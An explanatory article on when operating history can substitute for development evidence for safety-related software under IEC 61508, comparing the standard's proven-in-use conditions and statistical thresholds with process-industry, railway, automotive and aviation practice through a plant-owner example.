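# Proven-in-use and operating-experience arguments for automated control software under IEC 61508

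## Safety integrity levels and software faults

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such a system responding correctly to its inputs. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the standard in 1998, and the second edition, from 2010, is still in force. Most of its software rules concern how people specify, write, test and change a program. Under a few rules, a record of past operation can replace evidence about how the program was developed, if certain conditions hold.

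A plant owner has a programmable controller that has run for nine years without trouble, and wants to use the same controller, with the same software, to protect a new pressure vessel. But the manufacturer wrote that software before any customer asked for IEC 61508 paperwork, so the specification is thin, the test records are partial, and nobody kept minutes of the design reviews. Rewriting the software to the standard would be expensive, and the new code would have no service history. The owner would like the nine years of operation to count as evidence. Whether they can depends first on what the controller must do and how often it is allowed to fail.

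### What the standard covers

The software part of the 2010 edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), applies to any software in a safety-related system. This includes the operating system, firmware, communications software and operator displays as well as the application program. The plant owner therefore cannot present the application program and leave out the operating system it runs on. The standard also sets requirements for the tools that developers use to build the software. Medical equipment covered by its own standard, IEC 60601, is exempt.

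Many industries have their own standards derived from IEC 61508. Lundteigen (2026) writes in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text, that plant owners in the process industries mostly work from IEC 61511, while IEC 61508 itself is mainly for manufacturers. She adds that trust in programmable protection systems is recent. Electromechanical relays performed the logic before the 1980s, and when programmable controllers arrived, many safety engineers doubted that they belonged in protection systems, partly because a software fault could stay hidden for years until a particular operating condition triggered it. A fault could have stayed hidden in the same way during the plant owner's nine quiet years.

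The whole third edition of the IEC 61508 series is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The final vote on the new software part, IEC's 2026 edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, closed on 13 November 2026.

### Safety functions and their levels

IEC 61508 is organized around safety functions, which are actions that a control or protection system must perform to keep a specific hazard within tolerable risk. IEC (2022), in an overview of the standard, gives an example close to the plant owner's. A valve should open within two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to prevent a pressure vessel from rupturing. The hazard analysis determines what the function must do, and the risk assessment determines how dependably it must do it. In IEC's example, the function must reduce risk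 150-fold.

IEC 61508 does not cover hazards unrelated to what a system does. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) gives the example of a railway level crossing, where lowering the barriers before a train arrives is a matter of functional safety but lead in the barrier paint is not. Ladkin also considers the official definition of a safety function too narrow. It refers to a function meant to "achieve or maintain a safe state" of the equipment, which an airbag does not do, because the car is damaged just as badly with or without it. He suggests treating the airbag as an honorary safety function, though most engineers would simply call it a safety function.

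Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, that limits how often the function may fail dangerously. For functions called on rarely, the limit is on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when called on. For functions called on often or continuously, the limit is on the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

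| Level | PFD must be below | PFH must be below | PFH ceiling as an average interval between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | about 110 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 years |

A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act. A function with less than one demand a year is in low-demand mode, and PFD applies. A function with one or more demands a year is in high-demand mode, and one that works all the time as part of normal operation is in continuous mode; PFH applies to both. The valve on the pressure vessel is probably a low-demand function, because a well-run process should seldom reach 2.6 bar. A 150-fold risk reduction means a PFD of 1 in 150, or about 0.007, which lies in the SIL 2 band. A railway signalling system protects trains continuously,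 so its limit is a failure rate per hour.

The two columns set much the same limit at the dividing line of one demand a year. A function with a PFD of one in ten that faces one demand a year will fail about once in ten years, and the SIL 1 ceiling on PFH is equivalent to one failure in eleven years.

IEC also does not allow claims of a PFD below 10⁻⁵ or a PFH below 10⁻⁹ for a single safety-related system, because it considers these the lowest values that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. Lundteigen reports that some industries go further and rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions have to meet it.

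IEC defines PFD as unavailability, the probability that a system is not in a state to perform its function when a demand comes. This definition covers a valve that has rusted shut but not a program that runs normally and computes the wrong answer. According to the chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, the definition implies that if demands come far enough apart for the software to restart between them, the software is always available, so its average unavailability is zero however often it gets the answer wrong. A note under IEC's definition makes this reading doubtful because it counts failures caused by the demand itself as well as those already present when the demand comes. For software, it is more useful to treat PFD as the probability that the function fails when a demand comes. PFH does not have this problem. If failures occur at random with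 a constant average frequency, PFH is that frequency.

### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, such as a relay contact corroding or a capacitor drying out. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but a manufacturer with thousands of the same part in service can measure its failure rate, and an engineer can combine the rates of different parts into a PFD or PFH for the whole assembly. Adding a second identical part helps because two parts seldom wear out at the same time.

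A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Software does not wear out, so IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic. Adding a second identical copy does not help, because both copies fail together when given the same inputs.

In the 1970s designers worried mainly about random failures. IEC's overview attributes the need for integrity levels to the growing importance of systematic failures in complex systems. It cites a study by the British Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of the incidents, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%, so roughly two thirds of the failures were present before the system entered service. Changes after commissioning accounted for another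 20%. The sample is small, and the figures do not separate software from hardware. The large share for specification still matters to the plant owner, because a controller that has followed its specification for nine years can still be unsafe on the new vessel if the specification is wrong for that vessel.

### Why software has no failure-rate target of its own

IEC allots part of the PFD or PFH to hardware such as a sensor, but none to software. In the 2010 text, it acknowledges that the probability of systematic failure "cannot in general be quantified", and allows developers to claim that the safety function achieves its target if they have met all the requirements. In the vessel example, an engineer adds up the failure probabilities of the pressure sensor, the controller's electronics and the valve, and checks that the total stays within the target. The software adds nothing to that sum,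 but its developers must have used the methods that IEC prescribes for the relevant safety integrity level.

Those methods cover the whole life of the program, from the safety requirements through architecture, coding, module testing and integration to later modification. For each stage, IEC tabulates techniques such as coding standards, static analysis (examining code without running it) and performance testing, and the demands grow stricter as the level rises. Lundteigen explains that engineers need levels as well as probabilities because a programmer cannot tell from a PFD of 0.005 what to do, whereas a SIL stands for a degree of effort in design, tools and procedures.

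This effort gives an element systematic capability, which is rated from SC 1 to SC 4. The rating expresses confidence that the element's systematic safety integrity meets the requirements of the corresponding SIL when the element is used as its safety manual directs. Systematic capability is easily confused with SIL, and the third edition clarifies the distinction. A SIL is a requirement on a safety function, such as opening the valve at 2.6 bar, whereas systematic capability is something that an element, such as the controller or its operating system, has achieved. Strictly speaking, a "SIL 2 controller" is a controller with systematic capability 2 that can serve in a SIL 2 function. The plant owner's controller has no systematic capability yet, however well it runs, because nobody has demonstrated any.

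Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety at the University of Bielefeld, objects in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) that no one has reliably demonstrated a causal connection between the methods IEC 61508 prescribes and the quality of the resulting software. Formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to specify and check programs, are among the techniques the standard recommends most strongly for the most critical software. Ladkin gives the example of a company that assigns this work to a summer intern who wants to learn the proof tool. The intern may capture the requirements wrongly, or verify a design that differs from the one in the product, and the company can still claim to have used formal methods. His more basic objection is that a risk-based standard needs an acceptable rate of dangerous failure for every part that can fail dangerously,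 but IEC 61508 sets no such rate for software because in general nobody knows how to assess it. He notes that some people would call this incoherent.

The charge is partly justified, but inventing a target that no assessor could check would hardly have been better. The prescribed methods at least require developers to look for faults at every stage, though they cannot supply direct evidence about the finished program. Operating history is such evidence, which is much of its appeal and a reason to take the plant owner's request seriously.

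### The operational profile

If software fails identically every time the same conditions recur, it may seem that probability has no place in the matter. The chapter on Bernoulli and Poisson processes rejects that inference. The program's response to a given input may be fixed, but the inputs themselves arrive from a world that is partly random, and so the failures arrive at random too. (Some engineers remain unpersuaded, and their objection deserves a hearing of its own.)

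The failure rate therefore depends on both the software and its operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or situation reaches the software in a given use. Suppose the plant owner's controller contains a fault that shows itself only if the pressure signal drops out while the controller is restarting. At the old plant, where the power supply is steady, this might happen once in fifty years. At the new site, with frequent power cuts, it might happen every few months. The same code with the same fault would be reliable at the old plant and dangerous at the new site. Nine years of operation at the old plant would most likely have produced no failure that revealed the fault.

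### Three routes for pre-existing software

Pre-existing software is software written before, and not specifically for, the safety application in which someone wants to reuse it. IEC 61508 offers three ways to show that such software has the systematic capability it needs:

- **Route 1S, compliant development:** the developers followed the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults when they built the software.
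- **Route 2S, proven in use:** the software's operating history shows that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough.
- **Route 3S, assessment of non-compliant development:** an assessor examines the design, test and verification evidence that does exist, and judges whether it justifies the same confidence although the developers did not follow the standard.

*Use of Trusted and Verified Software Elements*, a page by the consultancy Risknowlogy, stresses that a justification for reusing software holds only for the intended application, configuration and environment, whether it rests on operating history or on existing verification evidence.

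The plant owner cannot use Route 1S, because the way the software was developed cannot be changed now. Route 3S is possible in principle, but it depends on the missing documents, and reconstructing them from the code may cost nearly as much as starting again. That leaves Route 2S, which sets conditions on how similar the old use is to the new one and how complete the records are.

Even if those conditions are met, nine years of continuous running provides only about 79,000 hours of evidence. The ceiling for SIL 1, the most lenient of the four levels, is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. A single controller's record is therefore shorter than the average interval between failures that SIL 1 allows, and showing with any confidence that the failure rate is below the ceiling takes several times that interval. Hours may also be the wrong measure for the valve on the pressure vessel, because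 that function has a PFD target. If the old plant needed the controller to open a relief valve only twice in nine years, the relevant evidence is those two demands.

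## How IEC 61508 lets operating history replace design evidence

The plant owner's request is common. IEC acknowledged in 2016 that software engineers often prefer to adapt existing software to a new application, which may differ slightly from the original, rather than write a safety application from scratch. Several parts of the standard contain rules for justifying such reuse with operating history, and IEC's committees have been revising those rules since at least 2013.

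### Why a service record is worth having

A rewrite would replace code that has had nine years of use in which faults could appear with new code that has had none. The paperwork would improve, but the vessel might be less safe. In the first edition of Part 7, a catalogue of techniques, IEC recommends well-tried components for much the same reason, to reduce the risk of "numerous first time and undetected faults". The catalogue's entry on trusted software also has an economic aim, which is to spare manufacturers from revalidating or redesigning a component for every new application if it already has a considerable operating history.

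Service can also expose faults that reviews and tests miss. Testers usually derive their test cases from the specification, so a program that follows a wrong specification will pass. At a working plant, the mistake may show up as a valve that opens late. Plants also produce conditions that the specification omits, such as a sensor that drifts in cold weather or an operator who presses two buttons at once. Faults in the specification were the most common primary cause in the British study of control-system incidents, so evidence that does not depend on the specification is valuable.

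Engineers already rely on operating history for compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, so it would be odd to refuse to consider it for the programs they compile. IEC advises developers to use a compiler that has shown no improper performance over many earlier projects, and to avoid one without operating experience unless they have some other assurance that it works. If a compiler has small known deficiencies, developers should note the affected language features and avoid them. IEC's table of contents for the 2025 draft of the new software part still lists a section on the confidence that developers can draw from a tool's usage history.

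But the comparison has limits. A popular compiler processes thousands of different programs, and developers test its output before anyone depends on it. A controller may spend nine years within the same narrow range of pressures, and its output goes straight to the valve. The case for accepting history is therefore strongest for software that runs in many copies at varied sites whose owners report failures, and much weaker for a single controller at a plant where conditions rarely change.

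### The definition and the conditions

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines proven in use as a demonstration that dangerous systematic faults in an element are unlikely enough for every safety function that uses it to achieve its required SIL. The demonstration must be based on an analysis of operating experience with a specific configuration of the element, so a long period of service is not enough by itself.

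The plant owner therefore needs evidence about the particular version and settings of the controller. General satisfaction with the manufacturer's product line is not enough. The evidence needed also depends on how the controller will be used. If it later takes over a SIL 3 function, the owner has to make the case again, so a buyer can learn very little from a "proven in use" label.

Clause 7.4.2.12 of Part 3, which covers software, contains the three routes for pre-existing software. For the conditions of Route 2S, it refers the reader to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2, which covers hardware and complete systems. According to The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, the applicant provides evidence as if the software were a piece of hardware.

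IEC summarized the conditions in 2005, when they had different clause numbers, and Omron, a manufacturer of industrial controls, reprints the summary on a support page about proven in use. The conditions are as follows:

- The previous conditions of use are the same as those in the new safety-related system, or sufficiently close to them.
- If the conditions differ in any way, analysis and testing show that unrevealed systematic faults are still unlikely enough for the required SIL.
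- The claimed failure rates have a sufficient statistical basis.
- The collection of failure data is adequate.
- The assessment of the evidence takes into account how complex and how novel the element is, how much it contributes to reducing the risk, and what would happen if it failed.
- The new application uses only those functions and interfaces of the element that meet the requirements.

The wording leaves a lot to judgement, especially the phrase "sufficiently close", which is itself disputed. The plant owner could have just as much trouble with the requirement for adequate data collection. If an operator at the old plant ever restarted a frozen controller without reporting it, the record is missing a failure. The last condition could also rule out most of the nine years. If the old plant used the controller mainly to regulate temperature and hardly ever to trip a valve, the temperature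 function may be proven in use, but not the trip function, which is the one the owner wants.

### What operating history cannot replace

Some design requirements still apply even when a proven-in-use claim succeeds. Omron reprints IEC's list of them, and they are in clauses 7.4.4, 7.4.5 and 7.4.8 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 Part 2.

Clause 7.4.4 contains the architectural constraints, which limit the SIL that a hardware arrangement can support according to how many faults it can tolerate. A single controller with a perfect record may still need a second one beside it, in case the first one's electronics fail. Clause 7.4.5 covers the figures for random hardware failure. Engineers still have to do the full calculation for the sensor, the electronics and the valve, even if the software has run well for nine years. Clause 7.4.8 covers what the system does when it detects a fault. If a self-test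 finds a damaged memory chip, for instance, the system might shut the process down, or raise an alarm and allow a limited time for repair. The designers have to choose the response regardless of the operating history.

Route 2S can replace only evidence that the developers followed the standard's methods for avoiding and controlling systematic faults. This still helps the plant owner a lot, because the missing specification, test records and review minutes are that kind of evidence.

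The 2010 edition also has a Route 2H, which is easy to confuse with Route 2S because both use field records. The H stands for hardware and the S for systematic. Route 2H is one of two ways to satisfy the architectural constraints. The other, Route 1H, is based on the hardware's fault tolerance and the share of its failures that are safe or detected by diagnostics. Route 2H is based on user-reported reliability data, held to a stricter confidence level, and requires a minimum fault tolerance for each SIL. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* lists Route 2H among concepts that resemble proven in use.

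Suppose a manufacturer has repair records for ten thousand pressure transmitters. The records can show how often the electronics fail, as Route 2H requires. They may show almost nothing about a software fault that all the transmitters share if the conditions that trigger it have not yet occurred at any site. A claim under Route 2S needs records of which software version ran where, for how long, and with what inputs. One good database could serve both routes, but the manufacturer would have to analyse it separately for each, and a successful hardware analysis would not support the software claim.

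### The thresholds in Part 7

None of these conditions includes a number. The best-known numbers are in Part 7, whose annexes are guidance, not requirements. The first edition of Part 7, from 2000, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted as an Indian standard in 2009, contains one set of criteria for field experience with systems and components (entry B.5.4) and another for trusted software modules (entry C.2.10).

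| | Field experience (B.5.4) | Trusted software (C.2.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Spread of use | 10 systems in different applications | Systems in different applications |
| Length of service | 100,000 operating hours and at least one year | At least one year, with operating time according to the SIL or a suitable number of demands |
| Failures | No faults, or only unimportant ones | No safety-related failures |
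| Pattern of use | No specific criterion | All experience relates to a known demand profile |

The threshold of 100,000 hours is modest, since ten controllers at ten plants would reach it in under fourteen months. The plant owner's single controller has run for about 79,000 hours at one site, which is too few hours at too few sites. The highest dangerous failure rate that SIL 1 allows averages one failure per 100,000 hours. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, software that fails that often has a 37% chance of running for 100,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Meeting the threshold therefore cannot establish even SIL 1 with any confidence. IEC does not use it for that purpose, and describes field experience as one of several measures for avoiding faults during system integration and validation.

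C.2.10 requires more operating history than the threshold for field experience. To show a failure rate below 10⁻² per demand with 95% confidence, the software needs 300 operational runs, and for 10⁻⁵ per demand with 99.9% confidence, it needs 690,000. In both cases, IEC allows years to be counted instead of demands, so 300 years of operation would show fewer than one failure per hundred years. That is about 2.6 million hours, some 26 times the threshold for field experience. A manufacturer with 300 controllers in service could accumulate that in a year, while the plant owner would need 34 controllers with nine years each. If the history is counted in demands, the owner may have only two of the 300 required.

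As printed, the criterion oddly applies its figures to "a non-safety-related failure rate", while requiring zero safety-related failures. According to a note beside the criteria, the non-safety-related failures matter because a failure that is not critical for safety in one context can be critical in another. For example, a display that freezes for ten seconds might be a nuisance at the old plant, but could be dangerous at the new site if operators there watch it to decide when to shut the process down by hand.

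Both entries include a warning about functions that have never run. IEC's example is a self-test routine that looks for hardware faults. If no hardware broke during the period, the period is no evidence that the routine can find a fault. The same applies to an operating system with hundreds of functions, where the applicant has to establish which ones the earlier applications used. A protection function is similar to the self-test, since it rarely has to act at a well-run plant. Most of the nine years of good service shows that the controller does not trip the plant needlessly, but not that it opens the valve at 2.6 bar.

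The records must identify each system and its version, its users, the period of use and the operating time. They must also describe how failures were detected and how the applicant chose the sites, which makes it harder to leave out sites where the controller had problems. Even with these records, IEC expects trusted components to be sufficient as the only measure only "in rare cases".

### What assessors ask for

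The 61508 Association's guide describes evidence that an assessor can check to decide whether the 2010 clauses are met. It mainly covers the software inside devices such as smart sensors and programmable controllers, and much of its advice on Route 2S is about how to count operating experience.

Operating hours depend on the number of copies in service and how long each one runs, so a spare controller left on a shelf adds none. The manufacturer needs auditable records of live copies, such as actual licence sales or downloads. Blocks of untraceable licences do not count because nobody can show that they were used. Assumptions about running time must be reasonable and verifiable.

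Failures are harder to count than hours, because users do not report all of them. The 61508 Association asks for a database of faults found both inside and outside the company, and for a justified estimate of the true fault rate. The applicant must also show that the fault density is declining overall. A decline is weak evidence on its own, because reports also decline when users get tired of making them. It is more convincing if the number of copies in use is growing.

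A declining fault density usually means that the manufacturer has been fixing faults, and every fix creates a new version. If no single version has enough hours, the applicant may want to add up the hours from several, and should then give the assessor a quantitative justification for treating them as one version. The applicant could also combine the routes. An early release with a full operating history could qualify under Route 2S, the changes since that release could go through Route 3S, and the developers would follow the standard in full from then on, under Route 1S.

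Finally, the applicant compares the result with the failure probabilities for the relevant SIL and attaches an estimate of confidence. The software also needs a safety manual listing its exact configuration, its outstanding issues, and the constraints the next engineer must observe. The 61508 Association advises that nobody can use the software in a safety-related system without evidence to support the manual's claims.

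The plant owner could supply very little of this evidence alone, because the manufacturer holds the sales figures, other customers' fault reports and version histories. In practice, Route 2S therefore suits manufacturers with a large installed base and good records. An owner with a single controller mostly depends on the manufacturer having kept those records.

### Why IEC wrote new conditions for software

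Part 2 covers the design and manufacture of safety-related systems "except software" (IEC 2010, abstract), so the software part was referring engineers to a clause in a document that excludes software. This mattered because similar conditions of use means similar temperature, vibration and electrical load for a relay, but a similar operational profile for a program. A clause for hardware gives an engineer little help in judging whether operational profiles are similar.

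A German committee drafted the replacement for the 2010 proven-in-use conditions for software, as Ladkin (2013) told a mailing list of safety specialists in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*. Members of the IEC team responsible for the software part of the standard met in Frankfurt in April 2013, and the chair, Audrey Canning, asked the Germans present for a proposal. They finished about three pages of clauses on 4 July. Ladkin thought the 2010 conditions were too lax and had also written a white paper with a hypothetical example of the problems that lax conditions cause.

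His first idea had been to treat a program as a finite-state machine, in which the current state and the next input completely determine what happens next. It failed for two reasons. Real software does not reliably behave like that, because some programming languages are ambiguous and compilers, linkers and perhaps the processor can introduce variation. There were also no mature statistical techniques for deciding, at a given level of confidence, whether observed behaviour comes from such a machine. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability statistics, suggested addressing the first problem with a model that has random transitions between states.

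Littlewood also explained to the committee, over four years, when past failures can be used to predict future ones. In Ladkin's summary of the requirement, the relevant statistical properties of the future use must be identical to those of the recorded past use, and the record must be accurate. This is much stricter than "sufficiently close". He adds that qualifying old software involves "both more and less" than matching these properties, which suggests that the committee did not consider the statistics sufficient.

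IEC published the new conditions in July 2016 as a technical specification, IEC TS 61508-3-1. IEC uses technical specifications when it cannot get enough support for a full standard or when the subject is still developing. The committee intended the text to replace the Route 2S wording in a future edition of Part 3. Until then, the 2010 wording stays in the standard, and the specification exists alongside it.

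The specification applies only to safety functions of SIL 1 or SIL 2. The 2010 clause has no such limit, so a manufacturer could still attempt a SIL 3 claim under it, though an assessor might well ask why the more careful specification stops at SIL 2. The valve on the pressure vessel is in the SIL 2 band, the highest the specification covers.

The documentation demands may be a greater obstacle for the owner. Under the specification, an element can count as proven in use only if a description of it is available, covers the previous use, and satisfies the same clause of Part 3 that governs the safety requirements for new software. The owner chose Route 2S because the controller's specification was thin, but now has to produce a proper one. The owner can write it as part of the documentation for the new safety function, even if it did not come with the software. Someone still has to work out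 precisely what the controller is supposed to do, which also helps in judging whether it has worked correctly in the past.

IEC also gives two technical warnings in the notes to the specification. One is that hidden internal states may make the software behave differently even if the new use exactly reproduces the recorded combination of conditions. The specification restricts reuse further for this reason. For example, a 32-bit counter that counts hundredths of a second will overflow after 497 days. If the old plant restarted the controller during maintenance every summer, the counter never overflowed, but it will at a plant that runs for two years between shutdowns.

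The other warning is that proven in use may be difficult to demonstrate when the inputs are analogue data or a clock signal. A push-button has two positions, and a record can show that the software has received both. The plant owner's controller reads a pressure sensor, and because pressure varies continuously, the software will never have received every value, let alone every sequence of values.

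### The third edition

According to Ladkin, the German committee's next task after the 2013 proposal was to revise Annex D of Part 7, which deals with the statistics. At the time, IEC expected the next edition of the software part in 2016. The draft of the new Part 7 went out to national committees on 14 February 2025, with voting open until 9 May.

The 2010 edition presents the annex as a probabilistic approach to determining software safety integrity for pre-developed software. In the draft, IEC gives it a more modest title, "Statistical evaluation techniques for in service software elements". The annex still has tables of the failure-free demands and hours needed, but they now come with a section on the conditions that make operating history "an effective guide to future use". Another section gives examples of difficulties with statistical models of software, and a short final one covers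 claims under Route 2S. Readers who use the annex to look up a number will find it harder to overlook the assumptions behind it. Part 7 also keeps its entries on field experience and trusted software.

The annex remains guidance, and the binding change is in Part 3, whose final text IEC registered on 1 June 2026. According to the list of changes, IEC has moved the requirements of the 2016 specification into clause 7 and extended them to systematic capability 3 and 4. For Part 7, IEC lists a revised Annex D with new wording, explanations and examples. IEC's list for Part 2 has no entry on proven in use, so the hardware clause probably survives in roughly its present form. The final votes on all three parts closed on the same day in November, and the standards listings still showed them as in development afterwards.

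The extension to SIL 3 and SIL 4 removes the SIL 2 limit set in 2016, which seems to favour people who want to reuse old software. But it adds conditions at those levels compared with the standard now in force, because the 2010 clause never had that limit. Many claims at SIL 4 are unlikely, since only software with an enormous number of copies in service could accumulate enough experience to support one. For the plant owner, who is working at SIL 2, the main difference is that the 2016 documentation demands will become part of the standard itself.

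## How other industries' rules credit service history

The plant owner would normally work from IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508. That standard has its own rules on operating history, as do the standards for railway signalling, road vehicles and aircraft. Nuclear regulators have their own practice. Where industries set a figure, it ranges from 10,000 hours to many millions.

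### Prior use in the process industry

Process engineers use the term "prior use" where IEC 61508 uses "proven in use". According to EEMUA's *Prior use*, a short definition from an association of industrial equipment users, an existing device can be used in a safety system if there is enough verifiable experience and data from very similar applications. The user then does not have to comply with the IEC 61508 methods for avoiding systematic faults. This is much the same credit as under Route 2S, but the plant owner makes the case, largely from the plant's own records.

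The process industry began crediting service history out of necessity. IEC acknowledged in its 2003 guidance, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), that very few sensors and valves on the market met IEC 61508. Many plants did, however, have lists of instruments approved over years of ordinary process control, from which they had removed those that performed badly. IEC allowed users to consider listed instruments for safety systems, subject to an assessment, if the list gave each device's version and both the user and the manufacturer monitored field returns.

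The same device, with identical hardware and software, can have different ratings under two standards. Fischer Messtechnik, a German instrument maker, states in a safety manual that one of its units is suitable for SIL 1 under IEC 61508 and, based on prior use, for SIL 2 under IEC 61511.

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) warns users that the requirements are very demanding. The plant owner must have at least:

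- a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones
- a way of assessing the data to determine the device's safety integrity and its suitability for the intended use
- evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable
- records of the hours the device has been in use
- evidence of the manufacturer's management, quality and configuration systems
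- records of firmware revisions
- proof that someone regularly updates and reviews the reliability records.

The owner can pay a supplier or system integrator to do the assessment but keeps overall responsibility for it. The manufacturer may have little reason to supply evidence for a controller it sold nine years ago. The first item may be harder still, because the owner cannot tell from a maintenance log entry such as "controller replaced" whether the old controller had shut the process down needlessly or had stopped protecting it.

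The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016, added a clause on changes to prior-use devices. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) explains that users must now identify each prior-use device by its revision number and keep it under a change procedure. If the device changes, they must evaluate the change and justify why the old evidence still holds.

IEC leaves the amount of experience largely to the user. The best-known figures come from NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industry, whose recommendation NE 130 covers sensors, valves and other field devices. *Alternative Ansätze zur Betriebsbewährtheit* (Bennerscheid and Kleinert, 2025) gives the amounts in the 2023 edition. A device needs 10,000 hours in ten different applications to qualify for general use, or 100,000 hours in one specific application to qualify for that one alone. (If the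 10,000 hours apply to each of the ten applications, both totals are 100,000 hours.) The status covers only one type or series of device, with its hardware and software versions, and the operator has to recheck it periodically or after any event that might affect it.

Under an earlier edition of NE 130, users could install a qualifying device alone in a SIL 2 function or in a redundant pair in a SIL 3 function, according to Process Engineering's *Namur highlights 'proven-in-use' safety issue*. They could also use a simplified SIL calculation.

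NAMUR first intended the procedure as a stopgap for devices not developed to IEC 61508. Bennerscheid and Kleinert report that operators in Germany must now show operating experience even for devices that do comply. NAMUR's *NE 130 has been revised* (2023) says this is because neither the manufacturer nor a certificate can usually guarantee that a device will suit the wide range of conditions in process plants. Problems often arise where the device meets the process, for example when a sticky product blocks the line to a pressure sensor. A year of use in the same product would probably rule out this problem, which a certificate based on the sensor's design cannot do.

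### Why programmable controllers get less credit

The plant owner can't use any of NAMUR's figures for programmable controllers or their input and output modules, because NE 130 excludes them as too complex. IEC allows prior use for some controllers, under conditions that depend on how freely the user can program them.

Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a contributor to the American committee on process safety systems since 1994, explains the prior-use clauses in a podcast. Prior use can support a device up to SIL 3 if it has a fixed program and the user can change only its settings, as with a smart pressure transmitter. The limit is SIL 2 for an ordinary programmable controller, for which the user writes the logic in a restricted language such as ladder diagrams. Prior use is not available for equipment that users program in a general-purpose language.

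Even at SIL 1, a good history is only one of four conditions for using an ordinary controller. The owner must also work out how the controller can fail dangerously, add protection against those failures, and prevent unauthorized changes to the program. Marszal describes the usual protections. The program sends a pulse on every cycle to a separate timer, and if the pulses stop, the timer cuts power to the valves and other field devices so they move to their safe positions. Each input is wired twice so the program can compare the two signals, and each output is wired back to an input so the program can check that its command took effect.

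The pressure vessel needs SIL 2, for which IEC adds a formal assessment with eleven further measures. For example, the owner must monitor whether the program's steps run in the right order and test the controller on a rig that changes many inputs at once. The owner must also find out what coding standards the manufacturer used for the embedded software, so the missing development records are a problem again. Marszal has been through this assessment for only two companies. One had old controllers on offshore platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, where replacing them would have cost even more. For new installations, he recommends buying a certified controller.

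Operating history counts for little on its own here, and even after nine good years the controller needs a lot of extra protection. IEC's caution is reasonable. According to its 2003 guidance, experience with simple ladder logic may not be relevant if the same controller will perform complex calculations or sequences. Unlike two pressure transmitters of the same model, which run the same program, two controllers of the same model may have only their operating system in common.

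Some users feared that IEC 61508 would become too strict for them. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a 2013 discussion on the mailing list where Ladkin presented the German proposal, Bertrand Ricque warned that the proven-in-use concept would become useless for end users and controllers. He also expected the standard to be inconsistent with IEC 61511 unless the committees aligned the two. The new conditions for software in the third edition of IEC 61508 make his second warning more pressing.

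### Railway signalling

The 2003 edition of EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling systems, set a higher figure. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, it recommended 1 million operating hours and at least two years of experience with different equipment, as quoted in Schäbe and Braband's *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015). It also required a safety analysis and detailed documentation of changes during that time, even minor ones. A 2018 edition has since replaced the 2003 one.

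About 57 units running continuously for two years would accumulate 1 million hours, which is feasible for a supplier with equipment along several railway lines. Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, and Braband, of Siemens, note that the standard does not explain the figure. They argue that standards committees should make engineers' work as easy as possible by setting minimum requirements, and leave assessors to ensure that applicants meet them.

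Their own requirements set no fixed number of hours and largely match IEC's conditions on similar use and complete failure records. They also require records of when each unit was out of service and when its owner stopped using it. Braband's employer makes signalling equipment, so he has an interest in workable rules, but these conditions are not lenient, since few operators record the days when a unit was switched off.

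### Road vehicles

Part 8, clause 14 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, offers proven in use as an alternative path to compliance. Analog Devices explains that ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence in the claimed failure rate. Equipment needs about 12 million hours without a failure to show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. IEC 61508 requires 30 million hours for the same rate at 95% confidence and 46 million at 99%. Both standards use the same statistical method, so the difference is due entirely to the confidence level.

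The required period is inversely proportional to the permitted rate. At the same confidence level, a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour requires 120 million hours, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires 1.2 billion. ISO's formula also allows for failures during the period, which increase the hours needed to support the same rate.

Under IEC 61508, service-history figures support a claim about systematic faults only, while under ISO 26262 they support a claim that the overall failure rate is low enough, whatever the cause. A carmaker may therefore not need to decide whether a failed control unit had a software fault or a cracked solder joint, which is often hard to tell from a workshop report. But if hardware causes most of the failures, the overall rate is weak evidence of the software's reliability.

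### Aviation

RTCA, an American body that develops aviation standards, distinguishes between predicting reliability from development data and observing it in service. Holloway (2013), a NASA engineer in the same mailing-list discussion as Ricque, quotes the relevant section of DO-178C, RTCA's guidance on airborne software. DO-178C offers no guidance on methods that predict reliability from factors such as program structure or the rate at which developers find defects because, according to RTCA, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

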